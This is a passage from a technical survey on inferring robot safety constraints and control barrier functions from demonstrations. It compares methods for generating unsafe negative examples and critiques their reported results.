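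A particular state can be proved to be a failure only if every other state on some lower-cost trajectory is known to be safe. The state just before it is therefore outside the failure set and at most $\Delta x$ away, so the boundary is also within $\Delta x$. If the room robot moves at most 2 centimetres between readings, the method can prove failure only within 2 centimetres of the boundary, a rim that makes up about 1.3% of the failure set. In continuous time, the rim shrinks to the boundary.

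A complete rim would protect a robot that starts outside, because the robot cannot jump over it in one step. But the demonstrations rarely establish the whole rim. If the demonstrator in the two-step example had gone straight through the origin, the cost would have been 2, the lowest possible. The disc of lower-cost positions would have had radius zero, so the demonstration would have provided no negatives, even with a wall 1 centimetre to the side. A shortest path provides information about the failure set only where the set forced it to bend. In one experiment, the method could not prove that cells along the long straight edges of an obstacle were failures, because no shorter route had only one state in that area.

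### When a safe state gets the blame

A continuous trajectory has infinitely many states, so an algorithm has to pick a finite number of them for the integer program. Suppose a trajectory with a lower objective value passes quickly through an obstacle and none of the chosen states falls inside it. If all but one of the chosen states are in cells already known to be safe, the program has to mark the remaining state's cell as unsafe, even if it is safe.

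Chou and colleagues saw this happen with the steered car. Some generated trajectories wandered into an area that no demonstration had visited, but still scored better than the demonstrations on the task's objective because they cut through the obstacle. The program wrongly marked a cluster of safe cells in that area as failures. When a later demonstration crosses such a cell, the algorithm discards the trajectory that caused the error. Choosing at least one state in every cell that a trajectory crosses prevents the error, provided that no cell is partly safe and partly unsafe. Without that precaution, the only guarantee is that a wrongly marked cell is no further from the failure set than the system could travel during the trajectory. The car's trajectories lasted up to 14.1 seconds at a speed of 1 unit per second, so this guarantee is very weak, but Chou and colleagues found the actual errors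 to be much smaller.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People are rarely optimal. If a demonstration costs $\hat c$, and the engineer knows that this is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible cost, then the proof still works for trajectories that satisfy

$$c(\xi) < \frac{\hat c}{1+\delta}.$$

Suppose the obstacle in the two-step example is a disc of radius 0.6, and the demonstrator passes at 0.8 to leave some clearance. The best cost is 2.72 and the demonstrated cost is 3.28, about 21% higher. Treating the demonstration as optimal would label the whole disc of radius 0.8 unsafe, although 44% of it is safe. With $\delta = 0.21$, the method labels a disc of radius just under the true 0.6. But if the engineer cautiously allows for $\delta = 0.64$ or more, the method labels nothing unsafe, because no trajectory has a low enough cost.

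The alternative is to give the trajectories in between a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, where people steered a car around a box and between trees, and the cost was travel time. If a person's drive cost $c$, they treated any trajectory costing less than $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. For a cost $c'$ between $0.9c$ and $c$, the probability was

$$p = 1 - \frac{c' - 0.9c}{0.1c}.$$

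If the person took 20 seconds, a 17-second trajectory was treated as certainly unsafe and a 19-second one as unsafe with probability 0.5. Cells now take values between 0 and 1, and the values along a faster trajectory must add up to at least $p$, the probability that it is unsafe. If a trajectory with a probability of 0.5 crosses five unvisited cells, each cell's value could be as little as 0.1. The average error was higher than in any of Chou and colleagues' other experiments, which they expected because some labels would be wrong. Treating every trajectory that takes less than $0.9c$ as unsafe, where $c$ is the person's time, is correct only if the person was within about 11% of the best possible time.

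### Parameters instead of cells

A grid works well when the constraint depends on one or two quantities. In a test on hilly terrain, one demonstration was enough to recover the steepest slope a robot could safely drive on, because the grid had only one dimension. In six dimensions, a grid needs far too many cells, and filling a layer with negatives has the same problem.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape described by a few parameters. A six-dimensional box needs only twelve, a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. The integer program now searches for parameters that put every demonstrated state on the safe side and, for every trajectory that does better than the demonstration on the task's objective, at least one state on the unsafe side. A state is certainly safe or certainly unsafe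 if it falls on the same side for all the parameters that fit the data. This allows conclusions about states far beyond the outer shell. For instance, if two opposite corners of a box are unsafe, so is everything between them. The sampler also no longer needs equations of motion, because a simulator can show where a sequence of actions leads.

In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to keep its gripper within limits on position and orientation, as it would when carrying a full cup. These limits form a six-dimensional box, and seven optimal demonstrations were enough to recover it almost exactly. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the limits on its three rotation rates could be recovered from two demonstrations.

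Chou and colleagues also collected five demonstrations from a person moving the arm in virtual reality. They used only trajectories with a cost below 90% of the person's, and let the program ignore some of these when they contradicted each other. At first, the result wrongly excluded a range of safe values for one angle. The fifth demonstration moved the arm through that range, which removed most of the error.

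The guarantee depends on choosing a family of shapes that contains the true one. When the number of boxes is unknown, the algorithm adds a box only if the current ones cannot fit the data. On a U-shaped obstacle that needs three boxes, it used two after the second demonstration and marked some safe space as unsafe, until the third demonstration made it add another. Chou and colleagues point out that the data alone can never show that there are enough boxes, because the demonstrations may not have touched every part of the constraint.

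They chose most of their demonstrations to be informative. Six chosen demonstrations were enough to identify the U-shape. With 35 random pairs of starts and goals, the method identified less of the obstacle because many of the routes never came near it. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, address this problem by choosing starts and goals for which the best route should touch the least certain part of the constraint. In tests that included a real robot arm, this recovered the constraint more accurately than random choices did.

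### When the cost or the dynamics are unknown

In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) stopped sampling lower-cost trajectories because they thought it unreasonable to require near-optimal behaviour from people, and thought engineers rarely know the cost function exactly. Their method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that hold when no small allowed change improves a trajectory. If a small change to a demonstration would lower the cost and the known constraints permit it, an unknown constraint must be blocking it at that point. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal, so the driver who passes the tree on the longer side no longer causes a false label. Qiu and colleagues use the same conditions.

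Other methods also sample trajectories but learn the cost first. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm tasks such as stacking cubes. They estimated the cost from demonstrations that the constraint did not affect, then simulated random actions and kept the trajectories with a lower cost than demonstrations that it did affect. They describe collecting both sets of demonstrations as cumbersome. The engineer must also know in advance which demonstrations the constraint affected. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) instead trains a policy to produce higher-reward behaviour and treats the results as a mixture of safe and unsafe states.

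Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine sampling with the KKT conditions and learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. Their algorithm takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and adds random noise to the actions, producing 64 variants. It simulates each variant in the learned model and computes

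$$J = r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{23} r_{23} + \gamma^{24}\, V(x_{24}),$$

where $r_h$ is the reward (a negative cost) at step $h$, $x_{24}$ is the state at the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The last term estimates the reward still to come after the 24 steps. It is necessary because a variant does not have to return to the demonstrated path, so it might gain reward now by ending up somewhere worse. The algorithm keeps the variants for which $J$ is higher than for the demonstrator's own actions.

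Zhang and colleagues prove that every such variant contains a violation if the demonstrator is optimal, the model is exact, and $V$ is the best reward that an allowed continuation can achieve, or minus infinity if there is none. In practice, they fit $V$ to the rewards that followed the demonstrated states, so the data include no states without an allowed continuation. A trajectory whose 24 steps end with a car speeding towards a wall can therefore look like an improvement, even though the car has not yet hit anything.

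The tests used five simulated walking robots with hidden limits. For each robot, the table gives the share of selected variants that really contained a violation and the share of their states that were violations. For a separate set of recordings from imperfect controllers, the last three columns give the share of states that were truly allowed, the share accepted by a network trained on demonstrations and negatives alone, and the share accepted by the full method.

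| Robot and hidden limit | Variants with a violation | States in violation | Truly allowed | Accepted, no KKT terms | Accepted, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 100% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 2.3% | 68.1% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 52.8% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92.2% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 95.3% | 86.7% | 51.2% | 0.9% | 36.0% |
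| Walker, forward speed | 100% | 96.9% | 25.9% | 4.3% | 20.3% |

The labels were mostly correct, even with a learned model. The walker's 96.9% is less impressive given that 74% of the states in the imperfect recordings also broke the limit. The figures also do not show how much the reward test contributed, because Zhang and colleagues compare the selected variants with those recordings, not with the variants the test rejected.

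The violations often came late. For the hopper, 8% of the selected variants broke the limit at the first step and 72% at the last. For the half-cheetah, the share rose from zero at the first step to 83% at the last. The training loss is nevertheless lower when the average constraint value over all 24 steps is high. This gives smoother gradients than a loss based on a single violation, but it also pushes safe early states towards the unsafe side.

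Correct labels were not enough to put the boundary in the right place. Without the KKT terms, the network rejected nearly everything the demonstrator had not done. This was partly due to a term that keeps the network's output close to zero on the demonstrations, but even without that term the network accepted less than the true share for every robot. A network trained on the negatives alone rejected every state, although on average it ranked safe and unsafe states better than any other version. The noise may have contributed to these rejections, because it pushed more than 60% of the altered action values to their limits, far from anything the demonstrator did. With the KKT terms alone, the network accepted too much for four of the five robots. The full method came closest to the true shares on average, but still accepted too little in every case.

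Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that needs additional recordings that may contain violations. Policies trained with the new constraint broke the hidden limits 35% to 97% less often. In four simulated mazes, the unsafe region found by the new method overlapped the true one by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. For both methods, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe, so the overlap comparison tests the shape of the learned region but not its size.

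All of these results used the true reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a network trained to predict reward values, violations increased for all five robots, by factors of 1.9 to 5.8. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well brought violations back down, but this requires knowing the true reward.

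## What happens when the negatives adapt to the classifier?

The methods described so far choose negatives by rules that ignore what the classifier has learned. As training continues, the classifier easily rejects most of these negatives, so they stop improving it. An adaptive method keeps replacing them with states that the current classifier accepts as safe. Some methods search for such states near the demonstrations, while others train a policy to reach them in simulation. Both produce harder negatives, but sometimes the classifier accepts a state because it is safe, and the method then mislabels it as unsafe.

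### Searching a shell around each data point

Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, developed an adaptive search for anomaly detection, where the training data contain only normal examples. They assume that normal data lie on a thin, well-sampled surface, so that most points more than a small distance $r$ from the data are abnormal. Writing $B$ for the classifier's output and $\theta$ for its parameters, they solve

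$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(B(x_i), +1\big) + \mu \max_{\tilde x \,\in\, N_i} \ell\big(B(\tilde x), -1\big) \Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss and $\mu$ is the weight on the negatives. The set $N_i$ is a shell around the data point $x_i$, usually covering distances from $r$ to $2r$. The inner maximisation finds the point in the shell that the classifier most confidently accepts, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to reject it.

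After some initial training on normal data alone, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Add a small random displacement to each data point.
2. Move the displaced point several steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which is the direction in which $B$ rises fastest.
3. If the point has ended up closer than $r$ or further than $2r$, move it back to the edge of the shell.
4. Label the point abnormal and update the network.

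This uses one search per data point instead of the dense covering that Robey and colleagues need. But it loses their guarantee, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere in the shell.

Whether the labels are correct depends on the radius $r$. In the example of the robot on a line, positions up to 1.5 are safe and the demonstrator stays between $-1$ and 1. If $r = 0.2$ and negatives must be at least $r$ from all the data, the search on the right covers 1.2 to 1.4. If $B$ falls with distance, the search always ends at 1.2, which is safe but gets labelled unsafe. A classifier that had correctly learned to accept 1.2 would then be trained to reject it. With $r = 0.5$, the search begins at 1.5 and the labels are correct. With $r = 2$, it begins at 3 and the negatives are easy to classify again.

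Checking the distance to every data point takes a lot of computation, so Goyal and colleagues require a negative to be at least $r$ only from the point that produced it. They report that the search still does not land on normal data, because the data lie on a thin surface and a step in almost any direction leaves it. This reasoning fails for the robot on a line, whose demonstrations fill an interval. The shell around 0 runs from 0.2 to 0.4 on each side, and every state there is in the demonstration data. Goyal and colleagues also give negatives a lower weight in case some are normal, but this does not help in safe regions that the demonstrator never visited.

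Their experiments used images, medical records and sound, not robots. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained on one class at a time and measured how well the classifier ranked that class above the others. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Averaged over the classes, gradient search scored 74.2 and random sampling from the same shell 69.3. Most of the gap came from a few classes, such as deer (73.6 against 56.1), and random sampling scored slightly higher on three.

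The best radius varied from 8 for aeroplanes to 40 for birds. Goyal and colleagues found that too large a radius leaves a loose boundary, while too small a radius makes the network overfit or fail to train. Irrelevant coordinates make the radius harder to choose. When they added eight coordinates of noise to points on a two-dimensional curve, they had to use a radius too large for the curve, and the boundary became inaccurate. Their remedy learns which coordinates matter, but it needs some real negatives.

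### Using a policy to find negatives

*Inverse constraint learning* generates negatives by training a policy. Like the method of Chou and colleagues, it assumes that the engineer knows the demonstrator's objective, but it does not directly sample trajectories that do better than the demonstrations on that objective. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The shorter one has a lion on it, but the simulator does not include the lion. A policy trained in the simulator to reach the goal quickly takes the short bridge, while the demonstrator takes the long one, so the algorithm infers that the short bridge is forbidden.

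Let $R(x,u)$ be the known reward for taking action $u$ in state $x$, and let $c(x,u)$ be the learned constraint, which is high for forbidden behaviour (the opposite sign to $B$). For any function $F$, let $J(\pi, F)$ be the total of $F$ that policy $\pi$ collects on average over a run. In the version by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, round $i$ has two steps:

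$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c_i) \le J(\pi_E, c_i),$$

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_c \; \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big[J(\pi_j, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big] - \Omega(c).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\Omega$ is a regulariser that keeps the constraint from changing too sharply. The first step trains the highest-reward policy that violates the current constraint no more than the demonstrator does. The second step chooses the constraint that best separates the learned policies from the demonstrator. This second step is a classification problem whose contrastive distribution consists of the states and actions that the learned policies produce.

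The simulator needs to reproduce how the machine moves but does not need to contain the hazards. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot walk through the walls of a maze, and the algorithm had to infer from the demonstrations where the walls were.

### From a table of states to a neural network

The approach began with Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who worked with a finite list of states and actions. They assume that the demonstrator chooses a trajectory $\xi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, so more rewarding trajectories are more likely but not certain. If a set $C$ of forbidden states and actions does not rule out any of the $N$ demonstrations, their likelihood is

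$$P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{n=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_n)},$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ still allows. Only $Z(C)$ depends on the constraint, and forbidding more trajectories makes it smaller. The most likely constraint therefore forbids everything the demonstrator did not do.

To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry forbid one state, action or feature at a time, choosing the one that eliminates the most probability, and stop when the improvement becomes small. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of travellers would take the short bridge, but all ten demonstrators take the long one. Forbidding the short bridge raises the likelihood of the demonstrations from one in ten billion to 1. Forbidding a detour that one traveller in a thousand would take raises it only from 0.99 to 1, so the algorithm can stop without forbidding the detour.

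The same rule makes the algorithm miss real constraints that rarely matter. On a 9 by 9 grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because someone travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right had almost no reason to move that way. With a lower stopping threshold, it added more constraints that did not exist, especially with few demonstrations.

Later work removed the restrictions of the original method. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allowed actions to have random outcomes, and *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximated continuous systems with a table of states. Anwar and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network $\zeta(x,u)$, which estimates whether an action is allowed. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to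 the network's parameters is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\xi)\big],$$

where $\zeta(\xi)$ is the product of $\zeta$ over a trajectory. The first term raises $\zeta$ on the demonstrations, and the second lowers it on the policy's trajectories. A separate penalty encourages the network to forbid as little as possible.

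Kim and colleagues addressed the remaining tendency to forbid any behaviour that the demonstrator did not show. They combined demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety constraint. A driver who never turns left on one errand may do so on another, which shows that turning left is allowed. In the maze, a network trained on one task learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs also failed, but one network trained on all the tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

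Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint belongs to the family being searched, some round produces a constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe. The difference in safety shrinks over more rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover the boundary of the constraint. Identifying the constraint can take as many different optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, which is 200 on a 5 by 5 grid with eight moves per cell. A safety filter needs an accurate boundary because it may have to correct a controller that pursues a different task.

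### Recovering the true safe set in the ideal case

Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning rejects exactly the states outside the true safe set. They start with a policy trained without any constraint and fit a classifier that separates its states from the demonstrator's. If $q(x)$ is how often this policy visits a state and $p(x)$ is how often the demonstrator does, the best classifier is

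$$c(x) = \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

This is the formula for logistic loss with the sign reversed. A safe demonstrator never enters a state from which failure is inevitable, so $p$ is zero there. If $q$ is positive everywhere, $c$ is infinite in those states. If $p$ is positive throughout the true safe set, $c$ is finite there.

The proof therefore requires that the unconstrained policy has some chance of reaching each state, and that the demonstrator has some chance of reaching each safe state. To ensure this, Qadri and colleagues assume that both receive a bonus for acting randomly. They also assume exact training and a perfect classifier. Under these conditions one round is enough, and the negatives don't have to adapt.

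In practice, the classifier needs a finite threshold. A safe state that the policy visits a thousand times as often as the demonstrator has a score of about 6.9. This is finite, so the state counts as safe under the theorem, but a classifier with a threshold below 6.9 would reject it. A safe state that the demonstrator never visited has an infinite score, like a doomed one. Qadri and colleagues recommend using many tasks because together the tasks cover more of the safe set than one demonstrator can.

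Qadri and colleagues tested this with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car driving past a circular obstacle, and compared the learned unsafe sets with ones calculated from the equations of motion. One car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other was about half as agile. In both cases the learned set resembled the calculated one, and the learned set was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the errors to areas with few demonstrations. Adding tasks took a lot of computation because every task required training a separate policy in each round.

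The learned constraint depends on the machine, so it can be wrong for another machine. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier examples needs 25 metres to stop, and a car with brakes half as strong needs 50. A constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes rejects the other car 40 metres from the wall, even though it could stop with 15 metres to spare. A safety filter using the constraint learned from the car with stronger brakes would accept the car with weaker brakes at 30 metres, where it can no longer stop in time. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that every constraint rejects, which should approximate the failure set.

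### Turning the labels into a barrier function

An inferred constraint is a classifier, and it does not tell a safety filter which actions keep the system inside the accepted set. Yang and Sibai therefore use it to label training data for a CBF. They call the result an *ICL-CBF*. Their method requires the dynamics, a simulator, demonstrations and a *reference controller*, which performs the task without regard for safety. It uses two networks, the constraint $c$ and the barrier function $B$, and repeats these steps:

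1. Simulate the reference controller from random starting states, without a filter.
2. Label each simulated state unsafe if $c(x) \ge \delta$, and safe otherwise.
3. Train $B$ on these labels with the three-term loss.
4. Simulate the reference controller again, this time with a safety filter based on $B$.
5. Retrain $c$ to output 1 on the states from step 4 and $-1$ on the demonstrated states.

In the first round $c$ is zero everywhere, so every state counts as safe and the filter lets the reference controller drive straight into the obstacle. The demonstrator never drives into it, so $c$ rises there, and in the next round $B$ learns to keep the controller away. The safety filter replaces the constrained policy that Kim and colleagues have to train in every round.

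The threshold $\delta$ has a simple interpretation. Yang and Sibai train $c$ with a squared loss. With equal numbers of simulated and demonstrated states, the best value at $x$ minimises $q(x)(1-c)^2 + p(x)(1+c)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c(x) = \frac{q(x)-p(x)}{q(x)+p(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c(x)\ge\delta \iff \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \ge \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.6$, which Yang and Sibai used for two of their four systems, a state counts as unsafe if the filtered controller visits it at least four times as often as the demonstrator. With $\delta = 0.3$, which they used for a pendulum, the ratio is about 1.9. Yang and Sibai found the results highly sensitive to this choice and suggest trying several values on validation data. If those data contain only safe demonstrations, however, this can detect false rejections but not false acceptances.

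Training $B$ in every round is slow, so Yang and Sibai also tested a shortcut that trains it only at the end. In earlier rounds, the shortcut searches a grid of actions for the one closest to the reference command that leads to a next state $c$ accepts. Looking one step ahead is enough only if $c$ already rejects states from which failure is inevitable. The shortcut reduced training time by 62% for a robot that can stop instantly but by only 20% for a quadrotor, where it also made the final filter less safe.

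### When the assumed goal is wrong

All of these methods treat a difference between the policy and the demonstrator as evidence of danger, which is valid only if the engineer has correctly identified the demonstrator's goal. In the earlier example, the driver brakes from 60 metres for comfort. A reference controller might keep the car at full speed until 30 metres from the wall, which still leaves room to stop. The car is then at full speed 40 metres from the wall in the simulations but not in the demonstrations, so the constraint rejects that state. Every negative between 30 and 60 metres is mislabelled as unsafe, even though the reference controller never crashes.

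The next rounds do not correct this. The filter now makes the car slow down at around 60 metres, as the demonstrator does, so the two visit similar states and the disagreement disappears. Convergence shows that the constraint reproduces the demonstrations, but not that it identifies the dangerous states. An overcautious reference controller causes the opposite problem. If it starts braking at 80 metres, the car never reaches a state near the true boundary, so there are no negatives there and the barrier function has to extrapolate.

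Yang and Sibai acknowledge that their constraint becomes conservative if the demonstrator departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. Their experiments do not test how serious this is, because the demonstrations came from the reference controller with a safety filter added.

An engineer can sometimes learn the goal from people instead of guessing it. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking across an empty floor and estimated a reward from their movements. They then used this reward to explain how 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle's central area but also marked three one-foot squares outside it as forbidden. This method works only if the engineer can record the same task without the hazard, which is possible for a movable obstacle but not for a cliff.

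### Imitating states without recorded actions

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do without a known reward and recorded actions. The demonstrations contain only states, and the barrier function itself supplies the reward for a policy that learns to imitate them. For two consecutive states $x$ and $x'$, they compute

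$$G(x,x') = B(x') - B(x) + \gamma\big(B(x)\big),$$

which is non-negative when the step satisfies the barrier condition in discrete time. Training raises $G$ on demonstrated steps and lowers it on the learner's steps. Another term pushes $B$ above zero on the demonstrator's states and below zero on all the learner's states, while a penalty keeps the slope of $G$ close to 1. The learner then tries to obtain high values of $G$, which moves it towards the demonstrations.

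Vishwakarma and colleagues added this barrier function to three existing imitation methods. GAIL and AIRL train a policy, and MPAIL is a planner that simulates 512 11-step action sequences before it moves. In simulation, they tested each method in a maze with a wall that was absent during training. They also tested four versions on a one-tenth-scale car, with five runs in each of four obstacle layouts.

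| Method | Maze: collisions (%) | Maze: average reward | Car: reached goal | Car: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5 | −0.030 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0 | 0.300 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3 | 0.455 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0 | 0.338 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0 | 0.246 | not tested | not tested |
| AIRL with barrier | 0 | 0.264 | not tested | not tested |

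The versions with a barrier function never collided in these tests, but some of them did so without completing the task. On the car, GAIL with a barrier missed the goal in 19 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to rule out occasional collisions, since a method that collided in 14% of runs would have about a one in twenty chance of completing all twenty without a collision. The new version of MPAIL, unlike the original, also trained on stored data from earlier policies, so the barrier function may not explain the whole improvement.

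The network that computed $B$ also received more information about obstacles than the method's general description suggests. Its three inputs were the robot's two coordinates and whether an obstacle occupied the cell beneath it. If the learner ran into obstacles during training and the demonstrator never did, the third input would directly distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. That would explain how the barrier function recognised obstacles in new places, but someone had to mark those obstacles on a map first. Nobody could do this for a hazard that has not been defined, such as tailgating.

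Labelling everything the learner does as unsafe also mislabels any safe route that the learner finds but the demonstrator did not use. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become too conservative when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to perform a task.

### When the policy catches up with the demonstrator

As a policy improves, it visits the same states as the demonstrator, so its states stop being useful negatives. When $q = p$, both scores derived above are zero, and the two terms in Anwar and colleagues' gradient cancel. Vishwakarma and colleagues similarly observed the scores of the learner's trajectories rise from large negative values towards zero during training.

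A missing signal is harmless if the constraint stays as it is, but retraining can erase what the constraint has learned. In the example with the two bridges, the first policy takes the short bridge, and the constraint learns to forbid it. The second policy takes the long bridge, like the demonstrator, so the newest data contain no negatives on the short bridge. A constraint fitted only to these data may no longer forbid the short bridge. The third policy may then take it again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

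Kim and colleagues avoid this by fitting the constraint against all earlier policies, which is why their second step contains a sum over $j$. After 100 rounds, the short bridge may account for only 1% of the negatives, but it still appears in no demonstrations, so the best constraint still forbids it. Vishwakarma and colleagues keep up to 200,000 past transitions for the planner. The drawback of old data is that they include safe states that early, poorly trained policies visited and the demonstrator did not.

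Training the policy can become unstable. Constrained reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty $\lambda c$ from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it once the policy complies. The policy responds late, so $\lambda$ can overshoot, and the policy then swings between excessive caution and violations. Kim and colleagues reduce these swings by also adjusting $\lambda$ according to how large the violation is and how fast it is changing.

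Anwar and colleagues save time by updating the constraint several times before training a new policy. To correct for the outdated data, they weight each step by the ratio of the new value of $\zeta$ to the old one. If $\zeta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight is 9, and a trajectory of ten such steps has a weight of about 3.5 billion. A few trajectories could then dominate an estimate, so the algorithm stops updating the constraint when the old and new policies differ too much.

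DROCC does not run out of negatives in this way, because its search always stays at least $r$ away from the point that produced the negative. Inverse constraint learning has no such minimum distance. By the last round, the filtered controller would have visited too few unsafe states to provide enough negatives for Yang and Sibai's final barrier function, so they used states from the unfiltered reference controller, labelled by the finished constraint. For the robot that can stop instantly, this gave no collisions, compared with 2.2% when they combined the filtered simulations from all earlier rounds. They suspect that the early constraints were so inaccurate that those simulations contained states unlike the ones the robot later encountered.

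## Which sampling method does best in direct comparison?

Yang and Sibai compared three ways of finding negatives on four simulated systems, and their own method, ICL-CBF, did best on all four. ICL-CBF takes its negatives from simulated runs of a controller that ignores safety. The iDBF takes them from unlikely actions, and the ROCBF relabels the outermost demonstrations as negatives. On the hardest system, the iDBF and the ROCBF both crashed in most runs, although the iDBF prevented almost all collisions when Castañeda and colleagues tested it. The two groups' demonstrators behaved very differently, which may explain part of the contrast.

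### Four simulated systems

For each system, Yang and Sibai took a reference controller that moves toward a goal without accounting for the danger, and added a safety filter to it to produce the demonstrations.

- The *single integrator* is a robot that can move in any direction and stop instantly, like the one in the room. It has to get past a round obstacle to a goal on the far side. There were 150 demonstrations.
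- The *inverted pendulum* has to balance upright within a narrow range of angles and angular speeds.
- The *Dubins car* drives at a constant speed and can only steer. It has to pass a square obstacle, and there were 100 demonstrations.
- The quadrotor, simplified to a vertical plane, starts tilted by about 72 degrees. It has to right itself and climb without hitting the ground. There were 60 demonstrations.

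Yang and Sibai also trained a barrier function on the same simulated states as ICL-CBF, but with the correct labels. Comparing the two shows how much performance ICL-CBF loses by inferring the labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that entered the failure set and the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | State variables | ROCBF: collided | ROCBF: succeeded | ICL-CBF: collided | ICL-CBF: succeeded | True labels: collided | True labels: succeeded |
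|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 2 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 80.6 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 3 | 69.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 75.0 | 0 | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The iDBF failed in 2.8% of the pendulum runs. On the quadrotor, it collided in 65.7% of runs and reached the goal in 2.8%. Yang and Sibai also describe its collision rate on the car as high. The iDBF did slightly better than the ROCBF on the pendulum and the quadrotor, but on the quadrotor both collision rates have a reported spread of more than 20 percentage points, so the difference there means little.

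On the single integrator, the ROCBF never collided, but it also failed to reach the goal in about 90% of runs. Judged by collisions alone, it would tie with ICL-CBF. The ROCBF did much worse on the Dubins car, possibly because the car cannot stop. If an overcautious filter finds no permitted action, a robot that can stop may stand still, but the car keeps moving.

Inferring the labels substantially reduced ICL-CBF's safety only on the quadrotor. About half of that reduction came from training the barrier function only at the end, as a shortcut. When Yang and Sibai trained it in every round, collisions fell from 17.1% to 9.3%. Using a barrier function also helped. When a filter instead searched a grid of actions for one that the constraint accepted, the quadrotor collided in 32.1% of runs, or 24.2% with a finer grid.

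### ICL-CBF had more information

Yang and Sibai tested their own method, ICL-CBF, which used more information than its competitors. The iDBF and the ROCBF need demonstrations and a model of the dynamics. ICL-CBF also needs the reference controller, and it trained on states that this controller reaches without a filter. The tests used the same controller, so ICL-CBF's training data already included the kinds of states in which that controller is unsafe. The demonstrator also differed from the reference controller only in being safe, as inverse constraint learning assumes.

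The choice of training states matters even within ICL-CBF. Training on filtered simulations from earlier rounds made the final filter less safe on the single integrator. The success rate with these states was 78.6%, 2 points lower than with the unfiltered controller's states, but this difference is within the reported spread.

The comparison therefore cannot show whether the iDBF failed because its labels were wrong or because its generated states were in unhelpful places. The barrier function with true labels does not settle this, because it used ICL-CBF's states. Giving true labels to the iDBF's generated states would separate the two causes.

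All four systems are also small, with two to six state variables, whereas Castañeda and colleagues designed the iDBF for camera images. Other recent comparisons do not fill this gap. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method avoided moving obstacles more safely and less cautiously than existing methods on real machines, but the method needs some labelled data. Vishwakarma and colleagues compared their method with imitation-learning methods.

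### Where the labels went wrong

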